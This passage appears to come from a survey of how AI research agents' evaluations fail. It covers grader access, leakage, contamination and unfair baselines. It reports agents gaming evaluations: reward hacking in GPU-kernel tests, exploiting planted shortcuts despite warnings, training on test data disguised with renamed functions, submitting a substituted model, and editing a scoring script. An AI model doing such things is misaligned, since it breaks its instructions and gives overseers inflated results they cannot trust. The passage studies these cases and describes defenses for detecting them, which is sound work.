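Even under hidden evaluation, choosing the final candidate by its test score would have added about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours. Part of that gain is luck on the test set, as in the 2025 experiments, so the real loss from choosing the wrong candidate is smaller. The evidence suggests that unreliable scoring was the main reason longer searches had stopped improving results. Memorization may also have contributed in systems that leave the labels with the agent.

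### A dispute about the test grader

Hidden labels protect a benchmark only if the people who run the agent keep them hidden. MLE-bench is a software package, so a team that uses it creates the test sets on its own computers and can grade any file of predictions against the answers with a single command. The team could therefore build a system that calls the grader during a run.

In February 2026, hundredwz submitted results for the agent system LoongFlow on behalf of its developers in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. A commenter objected that LoongFlow's published code graded every candidate against the private test answers and used the scores to guide its evolutionary search. The commenter said the developers had acknowledged this in an earlier discussion. The commenter considered it a form of data leakage, because Kaggle competitors have to choose models without seeing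 the private scores, and wanted a separate leaderboard for systems that search on test scores.

Another participant pointed out that many entries had no public code, so nobody could check whether they did the same. A maintainer of MLE-bench replied that teams do not have to publish their code or full methods, and that the leaderboard has a column showing whether code is available. The maintainer accepted the submission on 20 February.

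Chan and colleagues later marked LoongFlow for known leakage on the leaderboard they maintain, along with Disarray, the top entry. The mark applies when a team itself notes that its agent uses leaked test labels. LoongFlow had won medals in 62.7% of attempts, compared with 61.3% for each of the next two entries. In Toledo and colleagues' experiment, searching and choosing on test scores added 9.4 to 16.6 points, which gives a rough idea of how much those scores can help. That experiment used different agents and easier competitions, so the gain can't simply be subtracted from LoongFlow's result, but even a small part of it would account for a lead of 1.3 points.

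The commenter could raise the objection only because LoongFlow's developers had published their code. Twelve of the 26 entries on that version of the leaderboard, including seven of the top ten, had no public source code. All 26 had grading reports, but a report on a finished submission does not show how often the system called the grader during its search.

### How often agents interfere with scoring

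An agent can also raise its score by deliberately interfering with the evaluator, which is one form of reward hacking. The inflated score may look identical to one caused by an accidental bug. The distinction matters mainly when designing checks, because an agent seeking a higher score may find a way around a new check, while an accidental bug won't change in response to it.

Estimates of how often agents cheat depend heavily on what researchers count. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, a monitor confirmed cheating in 2.4% of attempts, and most of those were reruns of an unchanged model rather than interference with the scoring. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates using a different measure.

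AIDE² improves the code of a research agent, starting from a simplified version of AIDE. A second agent proposes a rewrite, runs the new version on a set of research tasks and keeps it if its solutions score better on private data. The agent being rewritten never sees those private scores. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested several versions on writing GPU kernels, a kind of task that had played no part in the selection. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. While working, the agent saw how much faster its kernel ran than the standard code when each was tested in isolation. The researchers later tested 38 combinations of kernel and complete training run, covering three kinds of model, to measure how much of the speedup remained.

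The starting agent reward-hacked on 55% of these combinations, the version halfway through on 39% and the final version on 32%. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years also did so on 39%. The test checks results, not intent, so the rates do not measure how often an agent meant to deceive. These rates also have a different denominator from the 2.4%, so comparing the two studies does not show that kernel writers cheat more than other agents.

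The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 combinations out of 38. The drop from 55% to 32% would be about two standard errors if the combinations were independent, but the same kernel can appear in more than one kind of training run, so the evidence for a decline is weaker than that. The final version's advantage over the engineers' agent is only three combinations, which could easily be chance. All the versions also come from a single run of AIDE².

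A real decline is plausible because AIDE² kept a rewrite only if it improved private scores, so an agent that inflated only the scores it could see gained nothing. The final version also reminds its language model, whenever it writes code, that private data will determine the score. Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

The scoring script for one research task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final version of the agent included a patch to prevent this, which the agent described as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure ...". Srikanth and colleagues note that AIDE² repaired the flawed evaluation when it might have exploited it instead. But even an honest repair can raise a score without making the agent better at research, and an agent that can repair its evaluation may also be able to damage it. The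 final version also did better than the starting agent on four outside benchmarks, so the repair cannot explain all of its progress.

### Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

Autoresearch relies on the agent to leave the scoring code alone. In a stricter design, the agent has no permission to change that code or read the labels, and the evaluator runs in a separate environment. The agent submits its predictions or trained model and receives a score. The evaluator records the score in a fixed format, so no language model has to find it among other numbers. This design removes self-chosen splits, inconsistent metrics, and bugs in the agent's own scoring code.

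The same approach works for the quick tests that agents use early in a search. The system in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* scores every candidate externally under identical conditions and makes the test more demanding as the search narrows. Scores from quick and thorough tests are not comparable, so if the test changes partway through a search, older candidates still under consideration should be rescored.

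Leaving an evaluator unchanged also preserves its mistakes. Chan and colleagues list several in MLE-bench. In a speech-recognition task, the preparation script puts far more kinds of label into the test set than it should, and in a chemistry task, the file of molecular structures leaves out the test molecules. They postponed the repairs because teams had already submitted results, and they plan a second version of the benchmark and a column showing which version each result used. An experimenter who finds a bug during a search must also choose whether to repair it immediately or wait, and after repairing it has to score the baseline again along with the candidates.

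Some evaluator bugs are easy to find before the search begins by scoring predictions whose correct scores are known. In the chatbot competition, predicting one third for every outcome should give a log loss of 1.10, but the faulty evaluator would have returned 0.0, exposing the error within seconds. Two other useful checks are that the correct answers get a perfect score and that they no longer do when their order is shuffled.

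When agents do report their own scores, the experimenter can still recompute them. This requires the agent to save each trained model along with the code that prepares its inputs. A program that the agent did not write then loads the model and scores it, first on the examples the agent used and then on fresh ones:

- If the score changes on the same examples by more than rounding, the agent's scoring code or the parser made an error.
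- If the score holds there but drops on fresh examples, the candidate owed part of its score to luck or to fitting the validation data.

Rescoring a model takes little compute because it needs no new training. It is worth doing for many candidates, not only the winner, since Toledo and colleagues found that agents had often produced the best model but selected another with a better reported score. A file of predictions is not enough, because it can't be used to score the model on new examples.

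The evaluator should also record every evaluation in a log the agent cannot edit or delete. A useful entry contains the time, the score, the evaluator version, the data used, and a digital fingerprint of the candidate's code and weights. The number of entries shows how many candidates the winner had to beat, which is needed to estimate selection bias. Repeated fingerprints reveal an agent resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

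A log of this kind would show every call to the test grader, so it could also have settled the question about MLE-bench entries without public code. But the teams run the grader on their own machines and could omit calls from the log. It would be convincing only if the organizers kept the test labels and ran the grader themselves.

Even a secure evaluator does not ensure that a model earned its score legitimately. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code of the winning solutions and flagged five of the 11 because the agents had used leaked answers, outside data or models whose earlier training gave them an unfair advantage.

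## Test information that leaks into training

Leakage can inflate a score even when the evaluator is secure. Researchers let test information into training long before agents did. As of May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 papers that had found leakage in their fields, affecting 648 studies in 30 fields.

### How test information gets in

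Test information leaks into training most simply when the same person or device has records on both sides of the split. Suppose researchers record the voices of 40 people six times each, half of them with Parkinson's disease, and split the 240 recordings at random. Nearly everyone will have recordings in both parts, so a model can match a voice to one in the training data and output that person's diagnosis, without learning anything that would help with a new patient. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) re-examined models that detect leaks in pipes carrying gas and liquid, and found that their accuracy fell from 93.3% to 62.6% when all the data from each operating condition had to stay on the same side of the split.

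It isn't always obvious which records belong together. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts how soon programmers will remove a line of code, and measures how often the model correctly identifies which of two lines will be removed first. The model scored 0.83 when the split kept each file together, about 0.75 when it kept each commit (one saved set of changes) together, and 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time. Lines from the same commit tend to last for similar lengths of time, and the split by file had put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

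Near-duplicate rows can also leak test information into training, even when the rows don't share a person or device. A photo may appear twice at different sizes, or the experimenter may create the copies. For example, if only a few customers in a data set cancel their contracts, a program can balance the data by generating artificial customers with values between those of real ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes how doing this before the training/test split places some of the artificial training rows very close to test rows.

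Other preprocessing can leak too, if the experimenter fits it on all the data before splitting. How much it inflates scores depends mainly on whether it uses the labels. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), a comparison on eight tabular tasks, rescaling features or filling missing values with the median of all the data had almost no effect on average. Duplicates, label-based feature selection and target encoding all inflated the scores.

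Target encoding replaces a category with the average target of its rows, such as a postcode with the average house price there. If every postcode has two houses and the average includes both, half of a test house's encoded value is its own price. Even if postcodes had nothing to do with prices, the feature would appear to explain half of the variation. With n houses per postcode the share is 1/n, so small categories leak most. Selecting features on all the data can also inflate the test score when there are many features and few rows. Among 10,000 meaningless genes measured in 50 patients, the best will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the diagnosis by chance, and the patients who later form the test set contribute to that correlation.

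A feature can also contain information that does not exist yet at the time of prediction. A hospital may want to predict at admission who will need intensive care, but its table may include a drug that patients receive only after the transfer. *LeakBench* (2026) tests for this with synthetic patient records. Baseline models that used only information available at admission scored between 0.25 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Naive baselines without this restriction scored about 0.45, with the whole difference due to leakage.

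In a time series, future data can leak even when each row looks correct. Suppose the target is a stock's return over the next 20 days. The returns starting on Monday and Tuesday have 19 days in common, so a random split that puts Tuesday in the training set and Monday in the test set leaks most of Monday's target.

With language models, test questions can leak into training in two more ways. The experiment's training mix may contain benchmark questions, either directly or inside another data set built from the benchmark. For example, an agent that downloads a collection of programming exercises may not notice that some are renamed test problems. Or the model's developer may have trained it, months before the experiment began, on web pages that include the benchmark, and the experimenter cannot undo that training.

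### Planted shortcuts in BAITBENCH

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) tested whether agents exploit a leak when they find one. It used three kinds of artificial data set, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but is useless on a hidden one. Each data set had 50 numerical features and 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. The agents worked in a loop modeled on autoresearch, with a read-only evaluator, and used the public test set as their validation set. Its labels were in the agents' folder, but the instructions forbade using them except through the evaluator.

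In the entity task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict

target = learnable signal + entity offset + noise

The learnable signal is a weighted sum of the features. The offset is a random number that is the same for all rows of an entity and is unrelated to the features. About 40% of the target's variance comes from the signal, 40% from the offset and 20% from noise. Each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set.

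If the target has a standard deviation of 1, a model that has learned the signal perfectly still has a typical error of √(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.77, because it cannot predict the offset. Averaging the entity's four training targets lowers the typical error to √(0.2 + 0.05), or 0.5. An entity's rows have nearly identical features, so the average contains both the signal and the offset, and the only remaining error comes from noise in the new row (variance 0.2) and in the average (variance 0.05, a quarter as much). The hidden test set contains only new entities, which have no training targets to average. On that set, a program that falls back on the overall average has a typical error of 1.0, compared with 0.77 for the model that learned the signal.

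The near-duplicate task has no entity labels. Each public test row has four near-copies in the training data, with exactly the same target. The target is again a learnable signal plus an offset that the features do not determine, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that learns only the signal has an error of at least about 0.8, but an agent can get an error of zero by copying the target of the nearest training row. The hidden set contains new rows that have no near-copies in the training data.

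In the no-signal task, the features are random numbers and the labels are coin flips. The best possible accuracy on new data is 50%, and the agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents and, in half of the runs, warned them that gains from leakage, duplicates or entity overlap did not count as success. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether each submission was reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of judgments that found reward hacking.

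| Agent | All runs | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Overall | 57.1 | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. The overall rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-duplicate task and 16.3% on the no-signal task.

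Looking up an entity's average is a sensible method if a company will make predictions for the same devices it already has data on. Without the warning, the instructions asked for the lowest error and did not mention that the real goal involved new entities. The runs with the warning are therefore better evidence that agents will break a rule, and the warning lowered the overall rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Prasad and colleagues compared 552 matched pairs of runs, and in 282 of them the agents reward hacked both with and without the warning. In those pairs, the warning made agents more likely to call the shortcut invalid, but they submitted it anyway. Asking agents to judge the validity of every experiment as they logged it made no difference to reward hacking.

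The judges saw the scores on the hidden test set and had instructions to count a submission as reward hacking if its score collapsed there, even if its code looked clean. The label therefore covers some ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate exploitation. A flexible model can pick up near-duplicates without the agent knowing they exist. Both judges flagged 681 runs, and in 409 of these at least one judge found the exploit in the submitted code. A third language model read what the agents had written in all 681 runs and found that in 59% the agent had named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid, while in another 33% the agent had raised only a general concern about overfitting.

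This also affects how to interpret the decline with data size, from 70.7% of judgments at 100 rows to 52.7% at 10,000 and 47.9% at 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think that larger data sets make the real signal easier to learn, which is plausible because 100 rows contain only 20 entities or 20 groups of copies, far too few to estimate 50 weights. But in the no-signal task, 100 rows leave just 20 public labels. The best of 20 models that guess at random would score about 71% on those labels, then fall back to 50% on the hidden set. With 20,000 public labels, the best would score 50.7%. An agent that simply keeps the best-scoring model is therefore more likely to appear to be cheating when the data set is small. The rate did not fall with size on the entity task, where the lookup works equally well at any size.

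The no-signal rate also leaves out some rule-breaking. Agents often read the forbidden labels and used them to compare models, but the judges counted this only if it affected the submission.

### Leaks that nobody planted

Models newer than the seven in *BAITBENCH* still misuse test data. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open research problems, using models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its error count includes one to four cases per system in which the agent used held-out data during development.

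Mistakes are also common when agents do ordinary data science. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, describes a study of 220 tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, and neither a stronger model nor a more elaborate system around it prevented this. Solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy. Choosing solutions by reported accuracy therefore tends to favor leaky ones, just as a search that relies on agents' own scores favors scoring errors.

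In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents had to predict 20-day returns and state how well their model would score. When agents tested their model on randomly chosen periods, 26 of 28 runs overstated the score by more than 0.2. When the instructions prescribed a gap between the training and test periods, no run overstated it by more than 0.049. Some agents found the problem without help. In tasks that let agents choose how to test, Claude Sonnet used random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in 5 and Claude Fable in none. Using a stronger model helped here, unlike in the 220 tasks, perhaps because overlapping returns are a well-known problem in finance.

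A correct result does not show that the method was sound. In *BuySideFlow* (2026), agents do investment research as of a given date and may use only data available then. Auditors found violations in 193 of 380 correct results and in 345 of 520 incorrect ones. Violations were not more common among the correct results because the benchmark compares the answer with a reference, and a leak does not necessarily bring the answer closer to it. But many violations were substantive, since changing a single event in the data altered the result in 111 of the 193 cases and crashed the program in two more.

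An agent can create the leak itself. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to reproduce a study on classifying noisy electrical-looking pulses and generated its own data. The agent gave each class a differently shaped curve and added noise. As a supposed improvement, it then fitted the same type of curve to each noisy pulse, which recovered the shape and therefore revealed the class. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the gain in the original study, and the agent took the match as confirmation.

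*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports a leak much like the one in the entity task. An agent searching for features that predict a workflow's score added the average training score for the same puzzle and group of workflows, and its apparent accuracy jumped. The researchers then changed the agent's instructions to forbid such averages. The agent also used the round of the search as a feature, and they dealt with that leak by removing the round number from the files it could see. Removing the information is the safer fix, because the warning in *BAITBENCH* achieved so little.

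### Training on the benchmark

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that train language models. Each agent receives a benchmark and a small base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours on one GPU, with internet access, to improve the model's performance on the benchmark. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling, writing and health advice. The agent may use any data and method, as long as it does not train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code or submit a different model.

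To enforce these rules, a language model reads the agent's code, training scripts and data preparation after each run. Among the agents that Rank and colleagues added in a later round of testing, it flagged contamination 23 times, involving five agents. The agents had obtained test data in several ways:

- Some loaded the benchmark and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 repeated a set of 448 science questions ten times, with a comment in the code saying that the purpose was to overfit.
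- Others copied test problems into their scripts as "synthetic" examples. Claude Opus 4.6 once added the suffix "_custom" to the function names and left the rest of the problems unchanged.
- Opus 4.6 also looked up which test questions its model got wrong and wrote training examples for those failures.
- In another run it used a public data set that contained problems derived from the benchmark.

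The last of these could easily be an accident, and so could a repeated error by GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which used the "train" part of a function-calling data set that contained the evaluation questions. Leaked test information affects the score in the same way whether or not the agent knew about it.

Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags across its 84 runs. Eight were on HumanEval, a programming benchmark on which it had only 12 runs. None of the 12 flags involved SmolLM3, one of the four base models. If each flag belongs to a different run, the monitor therefore flagged eight of the nine HumanEval runs that used the other three base models. Opus 4.6 also had the best overall score, and Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. The runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags, so capability is at most part of the explanation.

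Model substitution was rarer. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished version of the base model and noted this in a comment. Such a swap is easier to prove than contamination because the submitted weights match a public model.

A flagged run receives the untrained base model's score. The agent therefore gains nothing from contamination that is detected, but the replacement score does not estimate what the agent achieved. A run that mixed a few test questions into an otherwise good data set may have made real progress, and only retraining without those questions would show how much. Contaminated runs that the monitor misses keep their inflated scores, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor probably produces both false positives and false negatives.

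Explicit rules seem to have prevented much worse cheating. When Prasad and colleagues removed four of them from the instructions, the agent cheated in four of five runs on HumanEval and scored between 70% and 99%. Four runs with the rules scored at most 68%, even though some were much longer. The warning in *BAITBENCH* may have had less effect because it left the agent to decide whether a gain depended on a shortcut, whereas "Do not train on the test data" forbids a specific act.

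### Benchmarks the model already knows

Pretraining contamination can inflate an experiment's apparent progress in two ways. The model being trained may have memorized the test answers, or the agent running the experiment may have memorized which training recipe works best on the benchmark. In the second case, the resulting model can be good, but the agent has not discovered anything.

It is difficult to prove that a model was trained on test tasks or that this inflated its scores. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguish exposure during training from retrieval during the test and from leaks in the software around the model, because each requires different evidence. They tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and on similar tasks from the same repositories that are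 not in the benchmark. A model that does better on the benchmark tasks may have seen them, but those tasks may also be easier. They conclude that their results do not establish that the tasks were in the training data or that exposure to them inflated any scores.

Membership inference looks for traces of an individual test item in a model's output. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, trained a code model on a quarter of the problems from two benchmarks and tested whether their method could detect this. On one of these problems, the model still wrote incorrect code after training on the solution, but its answer had become more similar to the solution, and the method flagged it. A model can therefore train on a test item without scoring higher on it, so the number of contaminated items does not show how much the score is inflated.

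SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can be hard to separate from other faults. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites both pretraining contamination and errors in the answers as reasons to distrust such benchmarks. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 59.4% of 138 audited tasks had flawed tests, even though 93 professional developers had screened the benchmark. When a test requires an undocumented detail, a model may pass because it memorized the solution or fail despite writing good code.

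Agents that look up advice can retrieve a benchmark's solutions even if they haven't memorized them. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) studies agents that draw on lessons from past Kaggle competitions, two of which offered prizes for solving olympiad mathematics. One of the best entries to the second reuses code from the first one's winner, so an agent tested on the first could still find that code even if the first competition's solutions were banned by name. The remedy is to let agents learn only from competitions that came before the one they are tested on. Concerns about this kind of leakage are among the reasons MLE-bench's leaderboard has stopped accepting new entries.

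### Controls and their gaps

Preventing leaks depends more on the order of the steps than on any single tool. The experimenter should first group related rows, including any copies, then split the groups, and only then fit scaling, feature selection or oversampling, using the training part alone. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends comparing a split by row with a split by person. If the split by row gives a much higher score, the model is probably recognizing people. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) assigns each group to a side of the split by a fixed calculation on the group's name, because a random shuffle can move rows across the split whenever someone adds data.

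Splitting data by group protects against leakage only from groupings that someone has thought of, and it can also be too strict. Splitting the lines of code by repository gave the lowest scores, but it measured how well the model worked on unfamiliar projects, which was not the intended test.

Splitting data by time, with a gap at least as long as the period each target covers, keeps future data out of training. It does not remove features whose values were later revised, and a single test period may be unusual. In the finance study, 96% of valid runs had a negative score on the practice period, yet 98% had positive scores in all four rounds that counted.

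Searching the training data for each test row's nearest neighbor would have exposed two of the *BAITBENCH* shortcuts. In the near-duplicate task, copies are about 0.15 apart, while unrelated rows are typically about 10 apart. In the entity task, rows from the same entity are about 0.5 apart. Leaks are harder to find in text, because a paraphrased question may share few words with the original. Searching for exact matches would also miss training examples that an agent wrote after studying the test.

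Hiding the test labels, as AIRA2 does, also helps. In trials for *ScienceAgentBench* (2024), some agents skipped training and reported the test labels they had found, so the researchers replaced the labels with dummy values. This stops direct copying but doesn't remove overlap between the training and test rows, which the *BAITBENCH* agents could exploit without any test labels.

The best protection against pretraining contamination is test data from after the language model's training cutoff. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses 25 tasks from recent biomedical studies, but the training data of models with cutoffs after September 2026 could include those studies, so the benchmark will need new ones for each generation of models. An agent with internet access may also find the answers online, even if pages are filtered by date. New data can still have leaks that arise within the experiment, such as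 repeated patients or duplicates.

Reading the code and logs can reveal leaks that no split prevents, but automated audits vary greatly in what they catch. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) searched everything its agents could see for suspicious phrases and got 348 hits, none of which was a real leak. For instance, many systems use the words "ground truth" for examples they invent themselves. By contrast, 94% of the programs with automatic and manual flags in *BuySideFlow* contained violations, but the flags caught only 35% of all violations.

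Language models are better reviewers than keyword searches, though still unreliable. *Tampered ML* (2026) shows a model two versions of a research design, one with a flaw such as leakage or a mismatched metric, and asks which is sounder. The strongest models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, chose correctly in both orders of presentation 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A real audit is harder because nobody tells the reviewer there is a flaw. Good records help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) saves checkpoints and the origin of each result, and reviewers checked its claims more accurately than those of two other systems. A suspicious score can also point to leakage. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a classifier scored 0.86 on a task for which a cleaner test had given 0.75, and the difference turned out to come from leakage.

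The most direct check is a final test set without the suspected shortcut, like the hidden sets in *BAITBENCH*, with new entities and no copies. A model that relied on the shortcut will do worse there. The new set may also be harder for unrelated reasons, so the baseline needs a score on it too. To measure the effect of the leak alone, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a leakage-only ablation, which runs the same model with and without the leak and changes nothing else. The pipeline study did this for two faults. Correcting the split alone lowered accuracy by 30.7 points, correcting the features alone lowered it by 4.9, and correcting both lowered it by 34.2, slightly less than the sum. Neither method can find a leak that nobody suspects, and if the final test set comes from the same flawed source as the validation set, its score will be inflated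 too.

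## Weak baselines, unequal budgets and selective reporting

A gain can be free of luck, leakage and scoring errors and still not come from the change credited for it. The new recipe may beat the old one on fresh data only because someone tuned it more, gave it more computing power, or changed something else at the same time. New seeds and new test examples can't reveal this, because the difference between the two models is real, so the experimenter has to make the comparison fairer.

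### Tuning the new method but not the baseline

Suppose two recipes are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point, depending on settings such as the learning rate. If an agent tries 100 settings for the new recipe and runs the baseline once with typical settings, it will report about 82.5% against 80%. Unlike lucky seeds, good settings keep working when someone retrains the model, so the 2.5-point lead will remain in a retest, but it would disappear if the agent also tried 100 settings for the baseline.

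In an experiment loop, the budgets are unequal by design, because the starting script runs once and the agent then makes hundreds of attempts to beat it. According to Fortune, some critics said that Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, a family of automatic tuning methods that AI labs have used for years. Giving an ordinary tuning program the same budget as the agent would test that criticism.

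*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared classical tuning programs with LLM agents on autoresearch. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and ran three times. The tuning programs could change only 14 settings in the training script, while some of the agents could rewrite its code. All methods started from Karpathy's defaults, which score about 0.991 bits per byte.

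| Method | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Agent choosing the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent editing code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE, a classical tuning program | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Classical program and Opus 4.6 combined | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

Random search achieved about a quarter of the gain of the best code-editing agent, even though 56% of its trials ran out of memory. TPE, which uses earlier trials to choose new settings, achieved all of it. Ferreira and colleagues say that the Opus agent falls short of TPE, but the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error. Nobody had to choose a range for each setting in advance for the agent, an advantage the scores don't reflect. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*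 (2026) reports a similar result on tabular data. With 50 trials each, classical tuning matched or beat autoresearch on three of four data sets, though autoresearch ran only once on each.

Agents did much better against tuning in *Automating ML for Science*, where they tried to improve published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. A control experiment on six of the benchmarks gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same hardware and 12 hours, but let it run only tuning programs. On a chemistry benchmark, tuning alone improved the baseline by 1.4%, compared with 11.9% when the agent could change anything. On two others, one on DNA and one on dark matter, tuning alone recovered nearly half of the agent's gain. The original researchers had used fixed settings for the baselines of those two benchmarks, but had already tuned the other four. We would expect this difference if part of an agent's gain comes from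 tuning that nobody had done before, though six benchmarks are too few to prove a pattern.

The baseline's score also has to come from the same test as the candidate's. On a benchmark for finding field boundaries in satellite images, the published baseline scored 57.2, but *Automating ML for Science* reports 69.9 for its reproduction of that baseline. Images of five countries with difficult terrain were no longer available, which made the test easier. Claude Opus then scored 73.4, about 16 points above the published baseline but only 3.5 above the reproduced one.

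*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and computing power as the new method, and stating the tuning budget. A plot of the best score against the number of tries is more informative than a single budget, because one method may lead after ten tries and another after a hundred. For random search, one set of N results is enough to draw the whole curve. With the scores sorted from lowest (x₁) to highest (x_N), the expected best of n tries is

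Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If three tries scored 80, 81 and 84, the expected best is 81.7 after one try, 83 after two and 84 after three. An agent's later tries depend on its earlier ones, so its curve has to come from repeating the whole search. Ferreira and colleagues plotted such curves against training time. They show that classical methods reached the Qwen agent's final level about four times as fast as the agent did.

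### More compute, a stronger model or a better prompt

Suppose a new recipe reaches 84% and the baseline 80%, but the new recipe starts from a larger pretrained model and trains four times as long. If the baseline reaches 83% with the larger model, and 83.8% with the same longer training as well, the recipe itself contributed only 0.2 of the 4 points.

One of the largest gains in *Automating ML for Science* came against a weak baseline. The task was to find volcanic cones in images of Mars. Claude Opus replaced the benchmark's object detector with another standard one, and the detection score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. The new model is more useful for mapping Mars, but the gain mainly shows that the published baseline used an unsuitable detector. In other runs, where the agent had extra instructions to pursue bolder ideas, it used larger models and combined several of them, which made predictions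 take more than ten times as long on some image benchmarks.

However, more computing power doesn't explain every gain. On a carbon-forecasting benchmark, Opus first reduced the error from 0.604 to 0.515 by combining 14 models that took about 49 GPU-hours to train. With the extra instructions, it reduced the error to 0.391 by switching to a different architecture that needed less than 6 GPU-hours.

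Hints in a prompt are also a resource, and they are easy to overlook. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) studied ShinkaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs over many generations. Its default prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. ShinkaEvolve found the best known result of an earlier study in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. If a rival system had received only the plain prompt, a comparison would have credited ShinkaEvolve's search method with gains that came from the hints.

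Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, using equal prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. On one problem, all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem to allow more kinds of solution, all three reached 0.3482, a far larger gain that did not depend on the choice of search method.

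*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that a system can also seem better designed only because it ran more searches and kept the best result. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), which tests agents that periodically branch into four, controls for this by comparing them with a single agent that uses the whole budget and with the best of four independent agents that each use a quarter of it.

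### What a five-minute limit rewards

Under Karpathy's five-minute limit, some candidates complete more training updates than others. Suppose the baseline makes 1,000 updates in five minutes and scores 1.000 bits per byte. A faster attention routine allows 1,250 updates and lowers the score to 0.990, though its score after 1,000 updates would still be 1.000. Another change lowers the score to 0.992 after 1,000 updates, but it slows training, so the model makes only 770 updates in five minutes and scores 1.005. The loop keeps the faster routine and rejects the change that helps the model learn more from each example.

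The New Guard, a blog, describes an extreme case in which 127 autoresearch experiments were run on a laptop GPU. Every sophisticated technique made the score worse, and only making the model faster helped. A faster model costs less to train, but the speedup may depend on the machine. Even the default attention pattern in autoresearch can be very inefficient on small computers. The 11% cut in training time from Karpathy's two-day run is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from faster updates, better use of each example, or both.

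An experimenter can separate the two by recording how many tokens each candidate processed and comparing scores at equal token counts as well as equal times. Equal token counts favor larger models, which do more computation per token, so a comparison at equal computation is also useful when the model's size has changed.

### Finding out which change helped

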